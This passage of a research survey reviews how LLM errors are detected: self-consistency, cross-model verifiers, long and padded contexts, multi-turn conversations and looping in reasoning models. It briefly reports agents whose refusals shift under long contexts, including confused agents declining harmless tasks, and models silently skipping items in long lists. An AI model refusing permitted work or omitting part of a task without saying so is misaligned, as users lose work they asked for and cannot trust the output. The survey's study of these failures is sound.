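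The results for the other detectors are also informative, though less so for token probability, because a model that repeats an answer 16 times must give it a high probability. Probes lost 0.10 to 0.14, even though the definition doesn't force them to do badly. Tan and colleagues conclude that one model's internal states may not be enough to detect these errors. That seems too pessimistic, because a probe trained on the same dataset still reached 0.81. Probes are harder to use in practice, however, because they need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models don't have.

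### What reasoning changes

Tan and colleagues left the cause of self-consistent errors open. Training models to reason at length may make their errors more alike, but this is hard to test because reasoning models usually differ from other models in many ways. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode users can switch on and off without changing the weights.

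Each model answered every problem eight times, and Althoubi calculated pairwise agreement among the wrong answers. Reasoning raised this agreement in all ten comparisons, across two models and five benchmarks, by a median of 0.13. Because reasoning also changes which problems a model gets wrong, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning. Agreement rose with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems.

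Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which most samples were wrong, from 37% to 14% on average. A user of a reasoning model therefore sees fewer wrong answers, but when the model is wrong, its samples are more likely to agree.

When a model has a stable preference for a wrong answer, drawing more samples only measures that preference more precisely. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated each model's preference for particular wrong answers from some runs, then simulated independent samples with that preference. The simulation reproduced 81% to 93% of GPT-4.1's agreement on wrong GPQA answers and essentially all of the agreement for five open models.

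### Using a second model's internal states

A second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on just 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

Their remedy is a cross-model probe. A second model, the verifier, reads the question and the original model's answer, and a probe trained on the verifier's internal states gives its own error score. The program then combines the two:

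score = (1 − λ) × original model's probe + λ × verifier's probe

Tan and colleagues chose λ, which lies between 0 and 1, on separate validation questions. For Llama-3.1-8B on SciQ, with probes trained on TriviaQA, the method raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.73 to 0.83. Averaged over all models and datasets, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83 when the probes were trained on the other dataset and from 0.81 to 0.86 when they were trained on the same one. The check takes little compute because the verifier reads the answer instead of generating one.

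The gain could come from the verifier's different mistakes or simply from its greater knowledge. Tan and colleagues compared four verifiers for Qwen2.5-7B, whose own probe scored 0.825:

| Verifier | λ | Verifier's probe alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.25 | 0.813 | 0.836 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.50 | 0.813 | 0.845 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.85 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1.00 | 0.869 | 0.869 |

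With Qwen2.5-72B, λ is 1, so the combined score ignores the original model and the whole gain comes from having a larger model judge the answer. The two 3-billion-parameter verifiers give clearer evidence that it helps to use a verifier that makes different mistakes from the original model. Their probes are equally good alone, but the one from the other model family helps more when combined with the original model, though only by about 0.01.

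### Comparing answers when only the text is available

Users of commercial models can compare answers instead of internal states, as the full version of SAC3 does. To estimate how much better a detector could get without a second model, Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, trained a neural network to predict errors from the full table of similarities among ten samples. It did little better than the best existing formulas, which suggests that those formulas already use most of the relevant information in the samples. Adding a second model's answers raised this approximate limit on detection performance, in some cases even when the second model was weaker.

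To save money, their method calls the verifier only for some questions:

1. The original model answers ten times, and the program calculates the average disagreement among the answers.
2. If disagreement is below a lower threshold, the program accepts the answer. If it is above an upper threshold, the program flags it.
3. In between, the verifier answers ten times, and the program flags the original answer if the two models' answers differ too much.

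This trigger misses errors that the model repeats in every answer. If ten answers have the same meaning, their disagreement is near zero, so the program accepts them without calling the verifier. Lowering the threshold far enough would send these answers to the verifier, but the range would then include every consistent answer and would no longer be a middle range.

Results from Xue and colleagues suggest that using the verifier only in the middle range misses some of the possible gain in AUROC. Calling Llama-3-70B as the verifier on 40% to 49% of questions achieved 70% of that gain. To achieve 95%, they had to call it on 72% to 87% of questions, depending on the dataset. They don't report how much of the remaining gain came from self-consistent errors.

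Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) dispute the middle-range rule in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*. For five open models on ten tasks, they measured how much a model's samples differ from one another and how much more they differ from other models' answers. The second measure separated wrong from right answers best when the first was low. Even in the 5% of cases where a model's samples differed least, the second measure was clearly higher for wrong answers.

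Their final score adds the two quantities:

total = disagreement within the model + (disagreement between models − disagreement within the model)

The disagreement within the model cancels out, so the score is the average difference between one model's answers and those of the other models. If a model gives the same wrong date ten times and the other models give different dates, the disagreement within the model is 0 but the score is close to its maximum.

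Taking two answers from each of five models, instead of ten from one, raised average AUROC on all ten tasks, including by 0.15 on HotpotQA. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o's answers and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, so many errors still went undetected. The practical benefit can also be smaller than one would expect from the AUROC. If a user keeps the 80% of HotpotQA answers with the lowest scores, accuracy rises from 66.2% to 69.2%. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, it falls from 75% to 73%.

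Hamidieh and colleagues attribute the weak TruthfulQA result to questions with several valid answers. Models that share a misconception would also produce a weak result. However, Jiang's *DISCOUQ* (2026) found that mixing models helped on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Five agents based on one model, each with a different role, disagreed on 54% of questions, and the vote count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.80. A team that mixed two models disagreed on only 49%, but the AUROC rose to 0.88.

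### Mistakes that models share

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of shared errors, is less encouraging than the 9.6% overlap. It compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong on a question in the first set, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On the second set, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

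These figures are compatible with the 9.6% because the two studies measure overlap differently. Kim and colleagues count only questions that both models got wrong, and their models had a fixed list of wrong options to choose from. Tan and colleagues start from one model's self-consistent errors on open questions and count an overlap only if the other model repeats the same error every time. If a second model also misses 30% of the questions the first model got wrong, and picks the same wrong option on 60% of those, the overlap is 60% of the questions both models missed but only 18% of the questions the first model missed.

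Ding ran a small comparison across companies, testing GPT-4.1 and three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both wrong on 12 questions and chose the same wrong option on 6 of them. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 and chose the same wrong option on 10. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 48% to 63% of the questions, so between about a fifth and just under half of the answers they agreed on were wrong.

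More recent models also share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. The three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, three such judges provide as much information as

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56) ≈ 1.4

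independent ones. Errors were about as correlated between companies as among Google's Gemini models.

The correlation between leading models and small open ones was only 0.07. A weaker second model therefore adds more independent evidence, but it also raises many more false alarms. The figures from Hossain and colleagues show the size of the trade-off. Suppose a leading model with 92% accuracy makes 1,000 such judgements, and a user checks every case where a second model disagrees. The chance that both are wrong is

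p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation. This gives:

| Second model | Errors caught, out of 80 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Leading model, 92% accurate, ρ = 0.56 | 32 | 32 |
| Small open model, 66% accurate, ρ = 0.07 | 44 | 304 |

The small model catches 12 more errors but raises 272 more false alarms. Choosing a second model because it often disagrees may therefore just favor a weaker one. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that the models' ability explained 84% to 99% of the variation in how three common diversity measures ranked groups of models.

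Adding more models doesn't remove shared errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, fewer than the 90.5% the best single model got right, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A vote can only select an answer that some model gave, so no vote among these models could exceed 94.8% accuracy. Correlations between pairs of models gave an estimate of about 2% for these shared failures, so pairwise figures can understate how often a whole group fails. Shared failures limit how often voting can find the right answer, but if the models give many different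 wrong answers, the user can still take their disagreement as a warning.

### Two copies of one model

People who run models on their own computers can often use fewer resources by comparing two copies of the same model at different levels of precision instead of adding a second model. Quantization lowers a model's precision by storing each weight in fewer bits. The copies sometimes give different answers, so their disagreement might help detect errors.

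In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) tested this in November 2026 on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B answered, a lower-precision copy read the same prompt, and scores measured how far their probabilities differed. The best score had an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.682 for the entropy of the 8-bit copy's probabilities, which requires no second copy. With the larger Qwen3-1.7B, comparing the two copies did no better than entropy either.

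Khan and T also added random noise of the same size as the rounding error in a 4-bit copy, and the noisy copies detected mistakes about as well as the 4-bit one. Both kinds of copy come from the same trained weights, so they probably keep most of the original's mistakes. Heavier rounding makes the copies differ more but destroys what the model has learned. At 3 bits, the copy answered almost at random and disagreed with the original most when the original was confident, and the AUROC fell to 0.41.

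Moving each answer option by one place and asking the 8-bit copy again raised the AUROC to 0.732, but took about a third more computing resources than running the 6-bit copy. For these two very small models, this was more useful than changing the weights.

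## Changing the length and content of the context

A model may answer a question correctly when the prompt contains nothing else, but get it wrong after thirty pages of unrelated text. To find such failures, a tester keeps the question and the evidence needed to answer it fixed, changes the surrounding text and compares the answers. The test matters because models rarely receive a question by itself. A chatbot's prompt includes the earlier conversation, and an agent's includes files, web pages and tool outputs, unless the software has replaced that history with a summary.

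Researchers change the surroundings in six main ways:

| Design | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Neutral filler | Text with no bearing on the question, such as random numbers or one repeated sentence |
| Distracting text | Passages that resemble the evidence |
| Blank space | Thousands of space characters |
| Masked tokens | Filler that the model can't read but that still takes up positions in the prompt |
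| Moved evidence | The same evidence at the start of the prompt or right before the question |
| Several turns | One request, revealed piece by piece in a conversation |

These designs measure different things, and much of the dispute over long contexts comes from reading all of them as measures of length.

### Does length itself do harm?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether failure to find the relevant passage, a common explanation for errors in long contexts, fully accounts for them. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt, the question at the end and filler in between. In separate runs, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question exactly. With prompts of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%.

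The essays used as filler in that experiment might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces. In one example, the prompt sets x1 to 100, x2 to x1 and x3 to x2 + 46. Without filler, the model gives 146. After 25,000 spaces, it correctly writes that x2 is 100 and then concludes that it can't work out x3 because it doesn't know x2.

Finally, they masked the filler. A model gives every token a position number and, as it writes, draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. Masking stops the model from attending to the filler, but the position numbers keep counting through it. The model therefore reads exactly the same words as in the short prompt, with a gap of up to 30,000 positions between the evidence and the question. Accuracy still fell:

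| Task | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| HumanEval (short Python functions) | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

Du and colleagues conclude that a longer context alone hurts performance, even with no distraction. The commercial models they tested were less affected. With 30,000 spaces added, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on GSM8K and 1.0 on MMLU, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on GSM8K. The published figures for a Claude model are hard to trust because they are identical for two different tasks.

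Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this conclusion. In the main experiment, Liu hid one statement, such as "The secret code of the river is 4821", in a long prompt and asked for the code. Liu varied the text around the statement while keeping its position and the total length fixed. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same text, accuracy fell to between 48% and 54%.

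If length caused the loss, visible filler should reduce performance at least as much as masked filler, since the length is the same and the model has more text to process. Liu attributes the loss in masked tests to a jump in position numbers, which masking creates and which was absent from the model's training.

What does hurt, according to Liu, is text that competes with the evidence for attention. The share of attention that goes to the evidence is

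share = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

where s is the evidence's score and the sum runs over the scores of all the other tokens. Suppose, treating each statement as a single token, that the evidence scores 10 and neutral tokens score 0. A rival statement that also scores 10 then takes as much attention as exp(10), or about 22,000, neutral tokens. In tests of five small models on prompts of up to 2,048 tokens, the attention left on the evidence explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much the models lost. Length explained 2% to 8%. Liu measured attention without changing it, so these figures show that it predicts failure but not that it causes it.

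The experiments with competing text are weaker evidence than they look. Accuracy was 97% to 100% when no added statement gave the river a different code and 25% to 52% when at least one did. But a prompt that gives two codes for the river has no single correct answer, and someone picking one at random would be right half the time. Added statements that shared the format but named something else made almost no difference. The result is a good reason to remove contradictions from a prompt, but we can't conclude much from it about text that only resembles the evidence.

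### What each kind of padding measures

Finding a code is easier than answering an exam question, so the most useful comparison uses MMLU. Liu gave Qwen2.5-1.5B the questions with each kind of padding, at 4,096 tokens:

| Padding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
| Blank space | 36.0% |

The length is the same in the last three rows, but the loss ranges from 1.6 to 23.1 points, so length did not cause most of the loss from blank space.

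Visible neutral text comes closest to measuring how much length alone harms performance, because long passages of ordinary words and numbers are common in training data. Masking adds the effect of the position gap, and blank space adds the effect of a very unusual input, since few documents contain thousands of spaces in a row. Liu found no harm from blank space at 2,048 tokens, so the effect can appear suddenly as the padding grows.

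Moving the evidence next to the question tests whether the distance between them affects accuracy. Du and colleagues put both at the end of the prompt, after 30,000 spaces, and accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Distance therefore can't fully explain the drop. The spaces were still in the prompt, though, so an unusual reaction to blank space remains possible.

The essays are therefore the best evidence Du and colleagues have that length harms performance. They are visible, ordinary text, so neither a position gap nor blank space can explain the loss. But they are also readable prose on other subjects, which may distract a model more than random numbers do. Liu could have separated the effect of length from that of distraction by running MMLU with neutral text at 30,000 tokens, but the comparison stops at 4,096.

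Liu has the better case on looking up facts, but whether a longer context harms reasoning is still an open question, and Liu accepts that it may. We can infer little about the strongest current models from either answer, since the largest reliable losses come from open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Distracting passages and long lists

In practice, padding is rarely neutral. A search tool returns documents on related subjects, and a user pastes in a whole report. Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models*, kept a passage of up to 256 tokens containing the answer and put passages from other questions in front of it, leaving out any that contained the answer. They used 200 questions each from SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in one passage, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts:

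| Test | Model | 256 tokens | 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | GPT-4.1 | 63.5% | 57.0% |
| SQuAD | GPT-4.1-mini | 54.5% | 52.0% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1 | 57.5% | 30.5% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 50.5% | 26.0% |

In Dhara and Sheth's results, the loss on HotpotQA is about four times the loss on SQuAD for GPT-4.1 and ten times for GPT-4.1-mini, although they describe it as nearly twice. Most of the loss occurs by 1,024 tokens, a tiny fraction of the context length these models accept.

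They suggest that small losses compound when a question takes several steps. GPT-4.1 kept about 90% of its original accuracy on SQuAD. If each of two steps kept 90%, HotpotQA accuracy would fall to 81% of its original level, but it fell to 53%, so something else must contribute. One possible cause is how they cut the evidence. The facts for a HotpotQA question usually come from two documents, and a window of 256 tokens around the answer can leave one of them out. The model would then have to guess part of the chain at every length. The scoring program was also strict and accepted only answers that matched the key.

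Long inputs also tend to give a model more work to do. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, separated the amount of text from the number of items. They gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 items at once and asked for a total, such as the number of positive film reviews. All the models had handled each item correctly when given it alone. Success rates dropped noticeably above 200 items, and with 2,000 items every model succeeded less than 20% of the time.

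The number of items mattered more than the length. The rank correlation with success was −0.61 for the number of items and −0.37 for length. With the number of items held fixed, length had almost no relation to success. Adding irrelevant sentences to each item raised the average length from 136 to 326 tokens but hardly changed success rates.

Part of the collapse follows from simple arithmetic. A total is right only if every item is right, unless mistakes happen to cancel. If a model handles each item correctly 99.9% of the time however many there are, the chance of no mistakes is

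- 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 82% for 200 items
- 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37% for 1,000 items
- 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 14% for 2,000 items

These figures are close to what Chen and colleagues observed, so much of the decline could occur even if longer lists didn't make the model any worse at each item. But this can't explain all of the decline. When they asked for the answer to every item as well as the total, the runs in which Grok 4 Fast got any item wrong contained an average of 117 wrong items. Rare, independent mistakes would be spread over more runs, with fewer in each.

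Models skipped some of the items in 171 of 4,620 runs, often without warning the user, and the reply suggested splitting the work into batches in only 27 of those 171 runs. A user can check a total by sending the same items in smaller batches and adding up the results. The correct total is the same either way, so a mismatch shows that at least one total is wrong.

### One request over several turns

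People often explain what they want gradually. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, compared this with giving the whole request at once. One of their problems asks how long it will take a boy to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. They presented each problem in three ways:

- Full: the original text in one message.
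- Concatenated: the same facts as a list of short statements in one message.
- Sharded: one statement per turn, with a second language model playing the user.

The concatenated version controls for rewording. If a model does well on it but badly on the sharded version, the conversation caused the drop, not the new phrasing. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, with ten runs of each problem in each format. Scores on the concatenated version averaged 95% of those on the original, while scores on the sharded version fell by an average of 39%.

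To separate lost ability from lost reliability, they calculated two figures for each problem from the ten scores:

aptitude = 90th percentile

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112% from the full to the sharded versions. Laban and colleagues conclude that the models can still do the tasks, but much less reliably.

The definitions of aptitude and unreliability favour this conclusion. On four of the six tasks, a run scores either 0 or 100. A model that succeeds in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it then succeeds in only five, its aptitude stays at 100 and its unreliability rises to 100, so the whole loss is counted as lost reliability. Aptitude falls only when success becomes rare. The result does show that models often failed in some runs and succeeded in others on the same problem, and rerunning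 a conversation can expose such failures.

Lowering the temperature doesn't remove the variation. For GPT-4o, going from temperature 1 to 0 cut unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on full prompts, but it stayed at around 30 on sharded ones, even when the simulated user was also at temperature 0. A small difference in an early turn changes the turns that follow. Laban and colleagues found that models tended to guess at missing details, give a complete answer too soon and then build on it after the user had supplied the facts. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a similar pattern within single long answers, where earlier mistakes did more than length to cause later ones.

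Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that an early guess is a reasonable way to be helpful, and that conversations fail because the simulated user never objects to a wrong guess, so the model may take the user's next remark as approval. They used a second model to rewrite the conversation as one complete instruction, which recovered a substantial part of the lost performance.

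They also argue that better training can't solve the problem, because the user has left out information that no model could recover. That is true early in a conversation, but by the last turn of a sharded test the model has received every fact, and the same models do well when those facts arrive in one message. Training has also helped in practice. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (Li, 2026) rewarded a model for holding back when it lacked information, and its score on these tests rose from 62.6% to 75.1%.

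Splitting a request over turns does less damage in some settings than the 39% suggests. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, ran the same three versions with ten models that could look up documents, using 750 questions that require combining facts. They scored answers by F1, which measures the words an answer shares with the key. The table shows the points lost at each step, with a minus sign for a gain:

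| Search method | Rewording (full to concatenated) | Turns (concatenated to sharded) |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 11.7 | −5.2 |
| HippoRAG (a graph of linked facts) | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Average of all seven search methods | 5.8 | −0.6 |

On average, rewording therefore accounts for the entire loss. A keyword search works badly when the question becomes a list of vague clues, and a conversation gives the system several more chances to search. Without the concatenated version, Handa and Azad would have attributed the loss to the conversation. They also found that unreliability rose by 47% from the full to the sharded version, while aptitude fell by only 1.9 points.

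More recent models still lose accuracy when the user adds to or revises a request over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which includes tests of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, found that accuracy in these conversations fell by up to about 30% compared with a single message. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compares similar conversations with matched single-turn controls and reports losses that persist or grow as the conversation continues.

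### Agents and refusals

Long contexts can also change whether an agent refuses a task. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) added padding to the prompts of agents based on four models and gave them both harmless and harmful tasks. Task success often fell well before the prompt reached the model's official length limit. Refusal rates also shifted, in directions that differed between models and could not have been predicted from tests with short prompts.

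A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean that an agent is safer. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggers some of the refusals, and a confused agent may also decline harmless tasks. A developer who tests refusals only on short prompts doesn't know how an agent will behave late in a long job. Tests need to cover the context lengths at which the agent will work and include both harmless and harmful tasks, so that developers don't mistake a general loss of ability for caution.

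### Can a changed answer serve as a warning?

Nearly all of these studies compare average scores, and averages can hide changes that cancel out, as they do with rewording. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, looked at single questions instead. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four tests, and ran each question 20 times with this padding and 20 times without it. For question i, let Δᵢ be the share of correct answers with padding minus the share without. Their measure of instability is the average size of the change, whatever its direction:

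instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

If padding lowers a model's success on one question from 90% to 40% and raises it on another from 20% to 70%, average accuracy doesn't change, but instability is 50%. They also report the average drop among the 10% of questions that suffer most:

| Model and test | Change in average accuracy | Instability | Average drop in the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
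| GPT-5.4, MMLU-Pro | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| Mistral-Large-3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |

The last two measures would be above zero even if padding had no effect, because results vary by chance from one set of 20 runs to the next. Zhang and colleagues estimated this chance variation from the unpadded runs alone and subtracted it. Most studies of rewording lack such a baseline from repeating the same prompt.

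Reasoning step by step before answering reduced but did not eliminate GPT-4.1's instability on MMLU-Pro, which fell from 4.3 to 1.3. The average drop in the worst 10% fell from 19.7 to 6.4.

None of these studies tests whether a flip between a short and a long context is a good warning about a single answer, and no such test seems to have been published. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest how useful one flip might be. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on its own and q in the long context. Counting only whether each answer is right or wrong, the excess disagreement between the two contexts, calculated as for rewordings, is

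p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

If a question falls from 90% to 40% when the context changes, two runs, one in each context, will disagree 58% of the time. Two runs in the same context would disagree 33% of the time on average, so the excess is 25 points. Most questions change far less. For the 10% of questions with the largest drops on GPT-5.4, the average drop is 26 points, and the formula gives an average excess of at least 7 points. A user who runs a question once with the context and once without it will therefore see mostly ordinary variation between runs. The comparison becomes informative with several runs in each condition, or with a model as sensitive as Mistral-Large-3.

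A flip also doesn't show which answer to trust. Padding helped on some questions and hurt on others to a similar degree, so the answer from the short prompt isn't necessarily better. Zhang and colleagues found that a model's uncertainty without padding was modestly related to the size of the change (rank correlation 0.21) and almost unrelated to its direction. They calculated that uncertainty from how often the model was right, which a user can't do without an answer key.

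The length and kind of padding affect which questions a model answers differently. For GPT-5.4, the changes caused by 10 tokens of made-up words had a correlation of only 0.08 with those caused by 10,000 tokens. Changes under different kinds of padding, such as web pages and earlier questions, had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro. A test that adds only a few words can therefore miss questions the model fails in a long document. The affected questions also differ between models, so a developer who switches models has to run the test again.

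Comparing contexts might be most useful when the context misleads the model. *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025) found that misleading text could turn a right answer into a wrong one that the model gave with high certainty. Resampling with the same context would tend to miss such an error, but asking again without the text could reveal it. Correct text also changes answers, so this comparison would flag many answers that the context had improved.

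For a real document, the tester also has to decide what to remove. Du and colleagues had the model recite the relevant evidence and then solve the problem in a new prompt containing only that evidence. On GSM8K problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 35.5% to 66.7%. They used the method to improve answers, but a tester could also use it to compare the answer from the short prompt with the original answer.

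A shortened context fails if it leaves out something the model needs. *UT-ACA* (2026) starts with a shortened context and expands it when the model seems uncertain. Expanding the context unnecessarily mostly wasted computation, while failing to expand it when the model needed more evidence harmed the answers much more.

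## Why reasoning models repeat themselves, and what temperature shows

Comparing answers works only if the runs produce answers, and some never do because the model repeats itself until it runs out of tokens. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020) drew wide attention to this problem and showed that low-temperature decoding tends to produce repetitive text. Repetition became rarer as models grew and training data improved, but it has returned in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

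### How often models loop

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025), Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled each problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, giving 7,200 responses per model, each limited to 30,000 tokens. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

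A looser rule would flag ordinary mathematics as looping. Requiring only 10 tokens repeated 10 times raised the measured looping rate of OpenThinker3-1.5B from 30% to 84%. Nearly all the extra cases that were inspected were false alarms, such as a calculation that kept reusing one long expression.

These are the looping rates at temperature zero for two groups of models:

| Model | Responses that loop |
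|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |

Looping decreased in every model as the temperature rose. It was also more common on hard problems in all but the two Phi-4 reasoning models. OpenThinker3-1.5B, for example, looped in 51% of its responses to the 20 hardest problems and 13% of those to the 20 easiest, as ranked by its own accuracy at temperature 0.8. The Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems because they often found the correct answer and then got stuck announcing that they would present it.

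The difference in how often teacher and student models loop is the best clue to the cause. A student model learns from text its teacher wrote, a process called distillation. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had learned to imitate its teacher, QwQ-32B, perfectly, it would loop 4% of the time, as QwQ-32B does. Pipis and colleagues conclude that loops come largely from errors in what the student learned, and they describe two ways such errors could cause loops.

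### Avoiding a step that is hard to learn

Suppose that at some point in a solution, the next step in the training text is useful with probability 1 − p and cyclic with probability p. A cyclic step might restate a fact or start the solution again. It is the same in every problem, so it is easy to learn. The useful step is one of n equally common possibilities, and the model can't predict which one the problem requires.

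Let q₀ be the probability that the model gives the cyclic step, and qᵢ the probability that it gives useful step i. Training minimises the average loss

loss = −p ln q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) Σ ln qᵢ

where the probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one step to another can't reduce the loss, so

p/q₀ = (1 − p)/(n qᵢ)

for every i. Each probability is therefore proportional to its weight in the loss. The weights already add up to 1, which gives

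q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

Suppose the cyclic step has probability p = 0.3 and there are n = 5 useful steps that the model can't tell apart. The training text moves forward 70% of the time. The model also puts 70% on moving forward but splits it evenly among the five useful steps, so each gets 0.14 while the cyclic step gets 0.30. Greedy decoding takes the most likely step, so it always chooses the cyclic one. This happens whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, so with p at 0.3, three indistinguishable steps are enough.

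To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained a small model from scratch on map puzzles in which a road leads from the start to a junction with five exits, one of which leads to the goal. The training routes follow the correct road but return to the start with probability 0.3 at each point. Every step except the choice at the junction is easy to read off the map. Under greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of puzzles, although picking an exit at random would succeed in 20%. The looping disappeared with shorter roads, which made the right exit easier to learn.

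OpenThinker3-1.5B behaved similarly on a real AIME problem, which groups twelve letters into six pairs and alphabetizes each pair to form a two-letter word. The model kept restating how the words are formed. The researchers cut its text at the start of the final loop and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there. All five of the student's greedy continuations got stuck, and none of the teacher's five did. In 50 continuations at temperature 0.7, GPT-5, acting as judge, found a useful insight in one of the student's and 34 of the teacher's. This fits the proposed mechanism, but nobody can list all the steps available to a real model and check that their probabilities follow the formula.

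### Taking the same wrong turn again

Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. In a second version of the puzzle, each training route leaves the start by a random exit, follows it to the end and returns to the start if the goal isn't there. A perfect learner would give each exit a probability of 0.2, but the trained model gave some exits slightly more and others slightly less.

These errors persisted from one visit to the next. If they had varied, they would have done little harm. On consecutive visits to the junction, the model's most probable exit was the same 80% of the time. The model could have been copying its last choice, so the researchers also checked the second most probable exit, which greedy decoding never picks. That was the same 60% of the time. With greedy decoding, the model kept returning to the same dead ends and solved 44% of the puzzles. At every temperature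 tested above zero, it solved about 99%.

OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar when counting the eight-digit numbers that use each digit from 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. A bookkeeping mistake implied that the last digit was 0, which is impossible. The model noticed the contradiction, started again and made essentially the same mistake five more times.

Once text begins to repeat, each repetition makes another more likely. In both real examples, the probability of the likeliest next token rose towards 1 as the final loop continued. Pipis and colleagues reproduced this in the first puzzle by making one training example in a thousand an endless loop. These examples hardly affected the model at the start of a route, but after it had returned to the start several times, it was almost certain to return again. If each token in a repeated 30-token passage has a probability of 99.9%, the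 chance of leaving the loop during one pass is only 3%.

### Why more randomness hides the problem

The first puzzle also shows what a higher temperature can and can't do. Treat each step as a single token, with 0.30 for the cycle and 0.14 for each of the five exits. The usual temperature formula then gives:

| Temperature | Chance of the cyclic step | Average cycles before leaving | Chance that the exit taken is right |
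|---|---|---|---|
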